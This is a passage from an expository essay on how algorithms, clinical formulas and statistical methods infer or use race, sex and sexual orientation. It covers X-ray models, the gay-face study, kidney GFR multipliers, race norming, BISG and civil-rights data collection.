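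In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) also obtained a score of about 0.70 for insurance, using only X-rays without signs of disease. Jabbour and colleagues had found that a patient's age alone predicted Medicaid as well as the image did. Chen and colleagues tested age, race and sex together and concluded that these were unlikely to explain their result. Either way, nobody would infer from these scores that Medicaid patients are a natural kind of person. But 0.70 is far below the 0.97 for race, so the insurance studies don't explain why race is so much easier to predict.

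### What the networks might be detecting

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the researcher intended the model to use. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) lists known cases, including networks that detected collapsed lungs by recognizing the drains that doctors had already inserted to treat them, and a dataset in which the identity of the scanner predicted hip fractures perfectly.

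Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, showed that a network can appear to predict race by detecting sex or age. They trained networks on heart ultrasound videos from Stanford and tested them on videos from Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. The networks predicted sex well (0.85) and race poorly (0.63 to 0.71). The researchers then varied the share of men among white and non-white patients in the training data. When the shares were equal, the score for race was 0.57. As they made the white group more male and the non-white group more female, the score rose toward 0.84, close to the score for sex, because the network was using sex to predict race. Skewing the groups by age had the same effect. When they varied the racial mix instead, the scores for age and sex hardly changed.

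Measuring devices can also introduce racial information into data. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, matched 844 Black and 844 white intensive-care patients by age, gender, diagnosis and severity of illness. A model distinguished the groups from four vital signs alone with an AUC of 0.74. The most informative sign was blood oxygen, measured by a pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through the fingertip and whose readings vary with skin color. A model using the clip's readings with heart and breathing rates scored 0.72. When the researchers substituted oxygen readings from a line in the patient's artery, the score fell to 0.60. Much of the "racial information" in these vital signs was therefore probably the oximeter's measurement error.

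*An investigation into the causes of race bias* traced race prediction from heart MRI scans mainly to features outside the heart, such as fat under the skin and image artifacts. Networks still predicted race accurately when the researchers removed the heart from the images, but less accurately when they cropped tightly around it.

In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) reduced nearly 300,000 images to counts of pixels at each shade of gray. From these counts alone, a model could separate Black patients from everyone else with an AUC of 0.77. Exposure settings might explain that, so the researchers took images from a single model of scanner and held voltage and exposure constant. A network given the full images still had an AUC of 0.99.

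Those settings are only part of how staff take an X-ray. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites later work by William Lotter, which found that the patient's position contributes heavily to race detection. Staff often X-ray very sick patients from the front, in bed, but take the image from the back when a patient can stand. If one racial group tends to arrive sicker, the view becomes a clue to race. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, used an AI system that compares sets of images and describes the differences in words. They also concluded that models separate racial groups by how staff took the images and not by anatomy. This support is weak, because the system's top description matched the experts' answer in only 47% of benchmark cases.

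Nobody has yet identified everything the chest X-ray networks detect. Some of it may be anatomy that varies with ancestry, and some is likely to be the effects of unequal care. *To which reference class do you belong?* (2024), a study of brain images, raises the same question: "What exactly are we predicting?" A high AUC shows that the label correlates with something in the image, but identifying that something requires experiments like the one with the arterial line, which remove one candidate and measure how much the score falls.

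### Whether diagnostic models use race

A network that can learn to predict race doesn't necessarily use race when it diagnoses disease. Jabbour and colleagues tested the worst case by training networks on data in which a trait and a diagnosis always went together. When every patient with heart failure in the training data was of one sex and every patient without it was of the other, the network learned to detect sex instead, and its AUC for heart failure on normal data fell from 0.81 to 0.66.

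Real data are less lopsided. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to diagnose disease, froze it, and tested how well a new final layer could predict race from the network's learned features. The AUC was 0.64 on patients from the same hospital and 0.62 on patients from another, far below the scores of networks trained to predict race. Cropping the images around the lungs lowered the AUC at the other hospital to 0.59 and barely affected diagnosis. MIT's description of a 2024 study in *Nature Medicine* reported that diagnostic models do seem to use race, sex and age as shortcuts.

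Unequal error rates can't settle the disagreement, because groups differ in how sick they are. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) found that the rate at which a model wrongly called X-rays normal differed by about 20 points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Sutariya and Petersen note that racial gaps in missed diagnoses tend to disappear once researchers control for age, sex and disease. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models and traced the differences to the single cutoff that each model applies to everyone. The people who deploy a model choose its cutoff and can change it without finding out how the network detects race.

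That study also assigned each patient the race that appeared most often in their records, much as the team that cleaned the MORPH-II mugshots did. So a network can score 0.97 against a label even when a patient's records list different races.

### Sexual orientation from photographs

In 2018 the Stanford researchers Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski reported that a computer could predict sexual orientation from facial photographs. They took 35,326 pictures of white men and women from an American dating site and labeled each person gay or straight by the sex of the partners they were looking for. A network built to recognize individual faces turned each picture into numbers, and a simple statistical model predicted the label from those numbers.

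Given one photograph per person, the model scored 81% for men and 74% for women. With five photographs, the scores rose to 91% and 83%. Human judges scored 61% and 54%. These percentages are AUCs, so they measure accuracy on pairs of people. Given one photograph each of a gay man and a straight man, the model correctly identified which was gay 81% of the time.

Outside the study, nobody presents people in such pairs. Suppose that 70 of every 1,000 men are gay, the share that Wang and Kosinski assumed. If the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width in both groups, an AUC of 0.81 lets it identify 73% of gay men while correctly clearing 73% of straight men. Of the men it labels gay, the share who are gay is:

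(70 × 0.73) ÷ (70 × 0.73 + 930 × 0.27) ≈ 17%

About five in six of the men the classifier picked out would be straight. Someone who called every man straight would be right 93% of the time. Wang and Kosinski did a similar exercise with five photographs per man. Of the 100 men their model ranked as most likely to be gay, 47 were gay, including nine of the top ten. The model was much more reliable about the few men it ranked highest, which might be enough for a police force hunting gay men. Wang and Kosinski presented their work partly as a warning.

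They also offered a biological explanation. In their composite images, gay men had narrower jaws and larger foreheads than straight men, which they took as support for the theory that hormones in the womb influence orientation. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell replied that a camera held higher makes a jaw look narrower and a forehead larger, and that straight men tend to photograph themselves from below. They also surveyed 8,000 Americans about their appearance. Given one lesbian and one straight woman, guessing that the one who wore eyeshadow was straight, and flipping a coin if both or neither wore it, was right 63% of the time. Six more yes-or-no questions, about things like lipstick, glasses and outdoor work, raised the figure to 70%, close to the model's 74%.

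John Leuner repeated the experiment for a 2019 thesis with 20,910 new photographs and got 68% for men and 77% for women. His evidence supports neither side completely. He found no correlation between head angle and orientation, and his models gave similar answers when the same person changed makeup, glasses or facial hair. But a model given only heavily blurred faces, which showed little except color and brightness, still scored 63% for men and 72% for women. Lighting, skin care or the choice of photograph might explain those scores, but bone structure can't explain much of them.

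The images also came from people who were advertising for partners and had good reason to look the way those partners would expect. The study included no bisexual category. The model therefore used a picture that a person had chosen for a dating site to predict which of two labels that person had chosen there.

### Gender classification

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* audit (2018) used their Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of 1,270 portraits, to test commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces as male or female. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

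The companies soon released new versions. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17% at IBM. The test used the same faces, so the earlier errors must have come mostly from how the companies built their programs. Low accuracy for one group is therefore no better evidence of natural differences between groups than high accuracy is.

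In 2019 Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, Jacob Paul and Jed Brubaker collected 2,450 Instagram photographs whose owners had tagged them with words such as "woman", "transman" or "nonbinary". They tested four commercial services that classify gender from faces on these photographs. The services correctly classified 98% of the women and men, 87% of the trans women and 71% of the trans men. They misclassified every agender, genderqueer and nonbinary person, and more training could not fix this error because "male" and "female" were the only answers they could give.

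Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the gender feature of its face service. Newer models classify gender as one of many tasks. In 2024 Nouar AlDahoul and colleagues adapted a general vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to classify faces. It matched the dataset's gender labels 95.8% of the time and its race labels 81.1%. Both scores measure agreement with annotators rather than with how the people in the photographs identify themselves.

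### Experiments that swap names

In another kind of experiment, researchers change the label and observe how someone else responds. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, with names chosen at random. Résumés with names common among white people, such as Emily and Greg, got a callback 9.7% of the time, compared with 6.5% for those with names common among Black people, such as Lakisha and Jamal. In 2022 Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters reported a much larger test, with about 83,000 applications to 108 big companies, and found a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

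Language models make these experiments cheap, because a researcher can submit the same text thousands of times. If f is the model's score for an application, the test calculates:

gap = average of [f(text with one name) − f(text with the other name)]

The results depend heavily on the model and the task. Amit Haim, Alejandro Salinas and Julian Nyarko asked GPT-4 for advice about people with different names, such as how much to offer for a used bicycle. The advice tended to disadvantage names associated with women and racial minorities, but this mostly stopped when the question included a reference figure. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan found in 2024 that models used to match résumés with jobs favored white-associated names in 85% of tests. But in 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that when they added realistic details about the company, leading chatbots recommended Black candidates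 over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%.

Swapping the group named in a text can change the text's meaning, so the swapped versions don't always test the same thing. Angelina Wang gives the example of calling someone "articulate", which many Black Americans hear as an expression of surprise. The same word may be an ordinary compliment when the sentence is about another group.

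### Whether race is a switch

Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann turned this difficulty into a general objection in their 2020 paper *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* They were criticizing the causal models that some fairness researchers use. Carey and Wu describe the standard form, in which every variable in the model has an equation that sets its value from other variables and from outside factors. For an invented hiring case with A as race, X as schooling and Y as the employer's decision:

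X = g(A, outside factors)
Y = f(A, X, outside factors)

To test whether race affected the decision, the analyst changes A and keeps the equations the same. If the analyst also keeps X the same, any change in the decision is the direct effect of A. If the analyst recalculates X, the change also includes the effect through schooling.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the procedure assumes A and X are separate things with an arrow between them. In their view, many features that such models treat as effects of sex or race are part of what the category is. A society makes someone a woman partly through the work it expects of her and the way it treats her, so an analyst can't change her sex and hold those things constant. In the Virginia trials, the court that decided whether Atha Sorrells was white heard about her family's churches, schools, marriages and reputation. It is hard to say what an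 analyst would be changing if they changed her race and kept all of those fixed.

The objection is strongest against claims about a whole life, such as what someone would have earned if born into another group. Name-swap experiments make a much narrower claim. D. James Greiner and Donald Rubin argued in 2011 that researchers can study the race a decision-maker *perceives*, and can treat the moment of perception as the time of the intervention. An employer reading a résumé sees a name, which a researcher can change. If the employer calls Emily and not Lakisha about identical records, the employer has treated two applicants differently, whether race is biological, social or a legal fiction.

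The defense narrows what the experiment measures. The experiment can't detect earlier discrimination, for instance in access to the schooling listed on the résumé. Names also signal more than race. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, Ebony got more callbacks (9.6%) than Emily (7.9%), while Aisha got 2.2%. With around 200 résumés per name, some of that spread is chance, but employers may also have been reacting to class or age. The sociologist S. Michael Gaddis found that people were less likely to recognize a Black name as Black if it was common among children of highly educated mothers.

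Kohler-Hausmann has argued that an audit needs a theory of what race means before anyone can call a difference in responses to two names racial. Her critics can answer part of this by surveying people about the race, class and age they associate with each name, then choosing names that differ only in perceived race. But the survey respondents would then be defining race, as the common man did in Bhagat Singh Thind's case. That is often the right definition for detecting discrimination, since employers also act on common perceptions. The result describes how people respond to a sign of race and gives no information about the named person's biology.

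## Race and sex in formulas and estimates in use

Some formulas in everyday use give people different results depending on the race or sex in their records. Anyone can run such a formula with each label and calculate how much the label changes the result, but it is much harder to find out how much the label affected the person's life.

### Kidney function

Doctors assess kidney function by glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of blood the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. To measure it directly, they give the patient a tracer and track how fast the body clears it. Laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. Muscular people produce more creatinine, so a high level can come from poor kidney function or from large muscles.

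In 2009 a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration published an equation that American guidelines came to recommend. For a man with creatinine (Cr) above 0.9 milligrams per deciliter, it is:

estimated GFR = 141 × (Cr ÷ 0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

A 59-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.5 gets an estimate of 18.0 if his record lists him as white. If it lists him as Black, the estimate is:

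18.0 × 1.159 ≈ 20.9

According to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, Americans can start accruing waiting time for a transplant once their GFR falls below about 20. The white man can join the list at once, but the Black man has to wait until his kidneys are worse and his estimate before the multiplier is about 17.3. A study reported in DocWire News' *Waitlist Eligibility and Racial Disparities in Access to Kidney Transplantation* put the potential delay for Black patients at a median of half a year.

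The equation had only two values for race, so it applied the multiplier either in full or not at all to a man with one Black parent, depending on which race someone had entered in his record.

Sex changes the estimate by more than the race multiplier did. Without a race multiplier, a 59-year-old woman with the same creatinine level gets about 13.5 where the man gets 18.0, because women on average have less muscle. A transgender patient's estimate can therefore change this much depending on whether the laboratory's file lists "M" or "F".

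### The data behind the multiplier

The multiplier came from a statistical model fitted to data on 8,254 people from ten studies, about a third of them Black, whose GFR had been measured directly. At the same measured GFR, the Black participants had more creatinine on average, and multiplying their estimated GFR by 1.159 corrected for the difference. The researchers described race, sex and age as stand-ins for muscle mass and other influences on creatinine.

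However, the two groups of participants differed in more than race. About 11% of the Black participants had diabetes, compared with 37% of the others, and the model did not adjust for which study each person came from. The 1.159 could therefore partly reflect how the studies recruited people.

*Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* argues for keeping the multiplier. It cites a national health survey in which muscle mass averaged 11% higher among Black Americans than among white Americans, and points out that the multiplier implied only that Black people have more creatinine in their blood, not that they have better kidneys. The survey is evidence of an average difference, though some critics call the muscle explanation a stereotype. A better objection is that doctors were applying an average to individuals. *Estimated glomerular filtration rate equations in people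 of self-reported black ethnicity*, a British study, cites American research in which adding measures of body composition to an equation cut the correction for ethnicity from 20% to 3.3%. If that result holds generally, race was mostly a crude substitute for body composition, which a clinic could measure.

In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organizations recommended a new equation, which the same researchers had fitted to the same data without race. The researchers tested the alternatives on 4,050 other people, 579 of them Black. The table gives the median error in each group, in GFR points.

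| Equation | Black participants | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, creatinine only | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high |

These figures give defenders of the multiplier a real argument, because the difference in error between the two groups was about 3 points with the multiplier and more than 7 with the 2021 creatinine equation. But most of the participants had fairly healthy kidneys, and transplant decisions concern people whose kidneys are failing. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* looked at Black patients with a measured GFR between 15 and 45. Their measured GFR averaged 31.8, while the 2009 equation gave 34.9 with the multiplier and 30.1 without it, so the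 multiplier made the estimates less accurate for the patients closest to needing a transplant.

Cystatin C, a protein whose level depends less on muscle, avoids much of the problem, but laboratories test for it less often. In *Cystatin C–Based Equation to Estimate GFR*, Pottel, Björk and colleagues left out both race and sex and reported better accuracy than the common equations in groups from Europe, the United States and Africa. But the most accurate equation does not necessarily give the most equal access. Researchers quoted in UCSF's *For Black patients, nixing ‘race adjustment’ may improve kidney transplant odds* found that the new creatinine equation might narrow the racial gap in early waiting time more than the one that adds cystatin C.

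### What happened after 2021

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the national transplant list, has banned race in GFR estimates since July 27, 2022. From January 5, 2023, Black candidates whom the old equations had delayed could have their waiting time backdated, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*. Hospitals had to search old laboratory results for the date each candidate would have qualified without the multiplier.

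Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied the policy's results in 181,314 transplant candidates. HealthDay (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates received extra waiting time by June 2025. The median gain was 1.7 years, but the average was about 2.4 years (51,061 years in total) because some people gained far more. When the policy began, the transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and by 0.6 among everyone else, and the smaller rise was not statistically significant.

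The researchers measured how much transplant rates jumped when the policy began. This method assumes that nothing else changed Black candidates' chances at the same time. The ban on race in new estimates had started only six months earlier, so it may explain part of the jump. A general increase in transplants is a less likely explanation, because it should have helped other candidates too, and their rates changed little.

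Afterwards the rate fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings each month in both groups. Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund told HCPLive, in *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, that gains had flattened because the policy made up for a historical wrong but did not remove other barriers to getting on the list. That is plausible, but the matching decline among other candidates suggests that something affecting everyone also contributed.

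The policy reached fewer people than it might have. Fewer than one in three Black candidates received credit, and 7,484 of those who did had a transplant during the study, according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday. Some people have no earlier test to recalculate because they learn that they have kidney disease only when their kidneys fail. Others had tests that nobody could find. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that, at one hospital, 274 patients were eligible for review, 109 received credit, and 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records.

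The policy could have lowered other candidates' transplant rate, because there are too few kidneys and moving one person up the list moves others down. Khazanchi's team did not detect such an effect. But the number of transplants was growing, with a record 28,142 in 2023 according to the *OPTN/SRTR 2023 Annual Data Report* (2025), so other candidates' rate might have risen further without the credits.

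The new equation also makes some white patients wait longer. A 59-year-old white man with a creatinine level of 3.3 has an estimated GFR of 19.4 under the 2009 equation and 20.7 under the 2021 version, so he no longer qualifies unless another test shows a lower GFR. Using survey data, the equation's developers projected that it would put about 640,000 more Black adults, and 3.4 million fewer other adults, below a GFR of 60, a common threshold for diagnosing kidney disease. A lower estimate can bring earlier treatment, but it can also lead doctors to reduce a drug's dose or withhold it. There is much less evidence on whether patients' health has improved than on transplants. OPTN (2024) found that deaths on the waiting list had fallen among Black candidates two years after the ban, but they had also fallen in every other group.

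The correction depended on racial labels, because hospitals could not have found the people the multiplier had harmed if they had deleted race from their records when they removed the multiplier.

### Lungs and dementia scores

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties have moved away from adjusting for race. One of the oldest adjustments was in lung testing. A patient blows into a spirometer, and a doctor compares the volume of air with the volume expected from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. American laboratories commonly lowered the expected volume by 10% to 15% for Black patients. The historian Lundy Braun traced the practice to nineteenth-century work, including the measurements of Civil War soldiers that Frederick Hoffman later cited.

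If a patient's expected volume is 4.0 liters and the patient exhales 3.0, the result is 75% of the expected value, which many doctors would consider abnormal. Reducing the expected volume by 15%, to 3.4 liters, raises the result to 88%, and the same lungs look healthy.

Surveys of healthy nonsmokers found smaller average lung volumes among Black Americans, and defenders of race-adjusted lung function formulas argued that ignoring this difference would label healthy people as sick. But the surveys couldn't separate the effects of body proportions from those of poverty, polluted air and childhood illness, so the adjustment could treat harm as normal. The American Thoracic Society recommended a race-neutral equation in 2023.

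A year later James Diao and colleagues estimated that the change could raise annual disability payments to Black veterans by more than $1 billion and cut those to white veterans by about $0.5 billion. The change could also disqualify some Black applicants from jobs that require good lungs, such as firefighting. The old and new equations predicted symptoms and deaths about equally well, so accuracy gave little reason to prefer either.

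Race norming, which means scoring people against others of the same race, had a similar effect in the National Football League's concussion settlement. A federal judge approved the settlement in 2015 to compensate retired players with dementia and other brain diseases. Psychologists compared each player's test score with the score expected of someone like him:

adjusted score = 50 + 10 × (score − expected score) ÷ spread of scores

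In an invented case, a white player and a Black player both score 80 on a test with a standard deviation of 15. If psychologists expect 100 from the white player and 92 from the Black player, the adjusted scores are 36.7 and 42. With a cutoff of 40, only the white player counts as impaired.

Psychologists had developed such norms partly to avoid diagnosing dementia in healthy Black patients, whose average scores were lower for reasons that included worse schools. But when the norms were used in the settlement, a missed diagnosis cost the player his compensation and saved the league money.

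Two retired players, Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, sued the NFL over race norming in 2020. The league said doctors could decide whether to use the norms, but the players said it had challenged claims scored without them. A revised agreement ended race norming in 2022 and let Black players have old tests rescored. The Associated Press reported in August 2022 that 61 of the first 646 men to be rescored now qualified for dementia awards, and that nearly 250 more qualified for extra testing and treatment.

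The rescoring is unusually good evidence of the label's effect, because the men's answers stayed the same and only the scoring changed. It leaves out anyone who gave up on a claim before taking the tests.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The clinics and the league had a racial label for each person, but many organizations that want to check for discrimination do not. For example, American law generally forbids lenders to ask car buyers their race. Andrus and Villeneuve note that in many fields the law prohibits asking people their race but not estimating it, so analysts estimate it.

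Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers at the RAND Corporation published in 2009, estimates the probability of a person's race from surname and address. The Census Bureau publishes how people with each common surname reported their race, and how many people of each race live in each small area. BISG combines the two:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

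The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The analyst calculates the product for each race, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. The formula follows from Bayes' rule if, among people of the same race, surname gives no information about where they live. That assumption is convenient but not exactly true.

This example uses a surname for which 48% of the people who have it are Black and 46% are white, close to the 2010 census figures for Williams, and leaves out other groups. It assumes the country has 40 million Black and 200 million white residents. If 1,000 of the Black residents live in a neighborhood, P(place | Black) is 1,000 ÷ 40 million, or 25 in a million. The table shows the result for three neighborhoods of 1,200 people, with the products in millionths.

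| Black residents | White residents | Product for Black | Product for white | Chance the person is Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.48 × 25 = 12.00 | 0.46 × 1 = 0.46 | 96% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 0.48 × 5 = 2.40 | 0.46 × 5 = 2.30 | 51% |
| 50 | 1,150 | 0.48 × 1.25 = 0.60 | 0.46 × 5.75 = 2.65 | 18% |

The neighborhood with 200 Black residents has the same racial mix as the country, so the address adds no information and the estimate depends only on the surname.

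Kosuke Imai and Kabir Khanna tested a version of the method in 2016 on about nine million voters in Florida, where people state their race when they register. By adding details such as party and age, they identified more than 80% of Black voters while wrongly labeling 6% of other voters as Black. The method is less accurate for groups where surname and neighborhood are weaker predictors of race, such as American Indians and people of more than one race.

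Many analysts assign a racial label only when the estimated probability is above a cutoff, often 80%. With that cutoff, someone named Williams in the mostly Black neighborhood counts as Black, and one in the neighborhood with 200 Black residents gets no label. In the neighborhood with 50 Black residents, everyone named Williams counts as white, though almost one in five is probably Black. A 2014 study funded by a lenders' trade group applied the 80% cutoff to mortgage applicants who had stated their race, and found that it correctly identified less than a quarter of the Black applicants.

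The people a cutoff misses differ systematically from those it identifies. Suppose a lender approves 80% of white applicants and 65 of 100 Black applicants. Of the Black applicants, 40 live in mostly Black neighborhoods, and 20 of them get loans. The other 60 live elsewhere, and 45 of them get loans. If the cutoff identifies only the first 40 as Black, the Black approval rate appears to be 50%, and the measured gap is 30 points instead of 15. Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues found in 2019 that cutoffs usually exaggerated gaps in mortgage approvals, by an amount that depended heavily on the cutoff chosen. Weighting each applicant by the probability of belonging to each race, without assigning labels, tended to understate the gaps.

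In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Justice Department used BISG in a case against Ally, a car lender, which agreed to pay $98 million over higher interest markups for minority borrowers. Critics objected that the estimates inflated the harm and that some of the compensation would go to white borrowers. The second objection is strong, because estimates that work well for group averages can be wrong about individuals. Medicare uses a version of the method to compare care across groups, and economists have used it to uncover unequal tax audits.

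Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) and Walter Plecker's surname lists in 1940s Virginia both infer race from a name and a place, but Plecker used his lists against individual families. BISG draws on what millions of people reported about themselves, gives a probability that can be checked, and is usually used to compare groups. A wrong estimate in a lending study shifts an average, whereas a wrong entry by Plecker could invalidate a marriage. These differences depend partly on the restraint of the people who use BISG, since a landlord could use the same formula to decide whose calls to return.

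### Facebook's "ethnic affinity"

Facebook built racial estimates into its advertising system, which let customers choose audiences by "ethnic affinity", with categories for African Americans, Hispanics and Asian Americans. Benthall and Haynes explain that Facebook did not ask users their race and insisted that affinity was different from race. It assigned the categories based on users' activity, such as the pages and posts they engaged with.

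In 2016 ProPublica showed that an advertiser could exclude these groups from seeing a housing ad, although the Fair Housing Act prohibits racial discrimination in such advertising. Whether the categories measured identity or interests made little difference to the exclusion, because an ad that excluded the African American category was hidden from every user Facebook had placed in it, Black or white. Facebook stopped letting advertisers exclude people by these categories in late 2017 and removed the categories in 2020.

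Removing some of Facebook's ad-targeting options did not prevent discrimination. Benthall and Haynes cite research by Till Speicher and colleagues, who found other ways to exclude groups through the remaining options. In 2019 Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job ads aimed at the same broad audience and let Facebook's software decide who saw them. The audience for lumber job ads was 72% white and 90% male, while the audience for taxi job ads was about 75% Black. The researchers estimated the racial shares using voter records, because Facebook did not report them.

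In a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, Facebook's parent company, Meta, agreed to build a system that would reduce such differences in housing ads. The system used BISG to estimate the racial makeup of an ad's audience in aggregate, then adjusted who saw the ad next. The company, which had earlier sold inferred racial categories, was now using inferred race to check its own software.

Measurements like these can show which groups saw an ad, but not who else would have applied for the job or rented the apartment if the software had shown them the ad, because those people never learned that either was available.

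## Counting for civil rights enforcement and the moves to stop

People who never learn that a job or an apartment was available can't complain about being denied it. Since the 1960s, American agencies have therefore looked for discrimination in statistics as well as in complaints, using largely the same racial categories that earlier officials used to exclude people. This use in enforcement is the main evidence that the categories are not only tools of exclusion.

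Some civil rights advocates had opposed such counting. In 1965 Clarence Mitchell, the NAACP's chief lobbyist, warned that putting race on a civil service form could lead to discrimination. New Jersey took race off its birth and death certificates in 1962 and restored it soon afterward. National tables of births and deaths by race leave the state out for 1962 and 1963, so they can't show whether the gap between Black and white infant deaths there grew or shrank.

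In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the Supreme Court accepted counts as evidence of discrimination. Rodrigo Partida, whom a Texas court had convicted, argued that the county kept Mexican Americans off its grand juries. Census figures put the county's population at 79.1% Mexican American, but only 339 of the 870 people it had summoned over eleven years were. The number to expect from random selection, and its standard deviation, were:

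870 × 0.791 ≈ 688

√(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) ≈ 12

The actual number was about 29 standard deviations below the expected number, and the Court put the probability of that happening by chance at less than one in 10¹⁴⁰. The labels were crude because they rested largely on Spanish surnames, but misread names could not plausibly explain a shortfall of 349 jurors.

### Employer reports and Directive 15

In 1966 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against job discrimination, began requiring large employers to file an annual report, now called the EEO-1. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, explains that the requirement applied to companies with at least 100 employees and federal contractors with at least 50. They reported how many men and women, and how many people of each race and ethnicity, worked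 in each of ten broad job categories.

The first form listed "Negro", "Oriental", "American Indian" and "Spanish American" workers. The commission discouraged employers from asking about race and let them count by looking, so its main statistical tool at first relied on employers' judgments of their workers' race. The commission later preferred self-identification but still allowed observation when a worker declined to answer.

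According to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026), the reports usually can't prove discrimination on their own, but investigators often look at them first. A company with few Black managers, for example, may have had few Black applicants. Investigators can use the reports to decide where to ask questions.

Agencies used different lists of races until 1977, when the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Directive 15. The directive defined four races (American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White) and a separate category for Hispanic origin. OMB wrote that the classifications "should not be interpreted as being scientific or anthropological in nature", and that they should not determine who was eligible for a federal program.

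The definitions did not follow one principle. A Black person was someone with origins in any of the Black racial groups of Africa, while an American Indian needed ancestry and either tribal affiliation or recognition by a community. Agencies were to put people of mixed origin in the category that best matched how their community saw them, which resembles the test that the Supreme Court had applied to Bhagat Singh Thind in 1923. The officials who drafted the categories had planned to class people from the Indian subcontinent as white, but OMB put them with Asians after the Association of Indians in America objected. Indian Americans lobbied against being classed as white because the Asian category offered protection from discrimination. Fifty years earlier, Thind had needed to be classed as white to become a citizen.

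OMB revised the directive in 1997 and 2024.

| Version | Minimum categories | More than one answer | Someone of Lebanese descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Four races, with Hispanic origin separate | No | White |
| 1997 | Five races, with Hispanic origin separate | Yes | White |
| 2024 | Seven categories in one question | Yes | Middle Eastern or North African |

In 2000, after people were allowed to report more than one race, OMB told agencies enforcing civil rights law to count anyone who marked white and one minority race as a member of the minority race. The 1930 census used the same rule for the opposite purpose. The rule has a reasonable defense, since an employer who discriminates against Black applicants is unlikely to make an exception for those with a white parent, but it keeps the old boundary between white and minority.

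The 2024 revision tried to fix a different mismatch. CBS News cites census figures showing that 26.2 million of the 27.9 million people classified only as "Some Other Race" in 2020 were Hispanic. Many of them evidently did not identify with any of the listed races. According to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*, the imprecise data made anti-discrimination laws harder to enforce, though some researchers feared that a combined race and ethnicity question would blur the statistics on Afro-Latinos.

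### Tax audits without a race column

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't ask taxpayers their race, so its audit software can't use that label. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Hadi Elzayn and other academic and Treasury researchers tested whether this made its audits neutral. They studied about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits, and used an extension of BISG to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighborhood.

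Turning probabilities into audit rates is difficult, because the obvious methods are biased. Elzayn and colleagues used two methods whose biases run in opposite directions. An invented example has two areas, in which the analyst knows only these figures:

| Area | Taxpayers | Estimated chance that a taxpayer is Black | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10,000 | 80% | 140 |
| South | 10,000 | 20% | 60 |

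One method weights every taxpayer by the probability of being Black. The estimated Black audit rate is:

(0.8 × 140 + 0.2 × 60) ÷ (0.8 × 10,000 + 0.2 × 10,000) = 1.24%

The same calculation with the probabilities reversed gives 0.76% for everyone else, a gap of 0.48 points.

The other method fits a straight line. The audit rate rises by 0.8 percentage points, from 0.6% to 1.4%, as the probability rises by 60 points. Extending the line to cover probabilities from 0% to 100% gives a gap of 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or 1.33 points.

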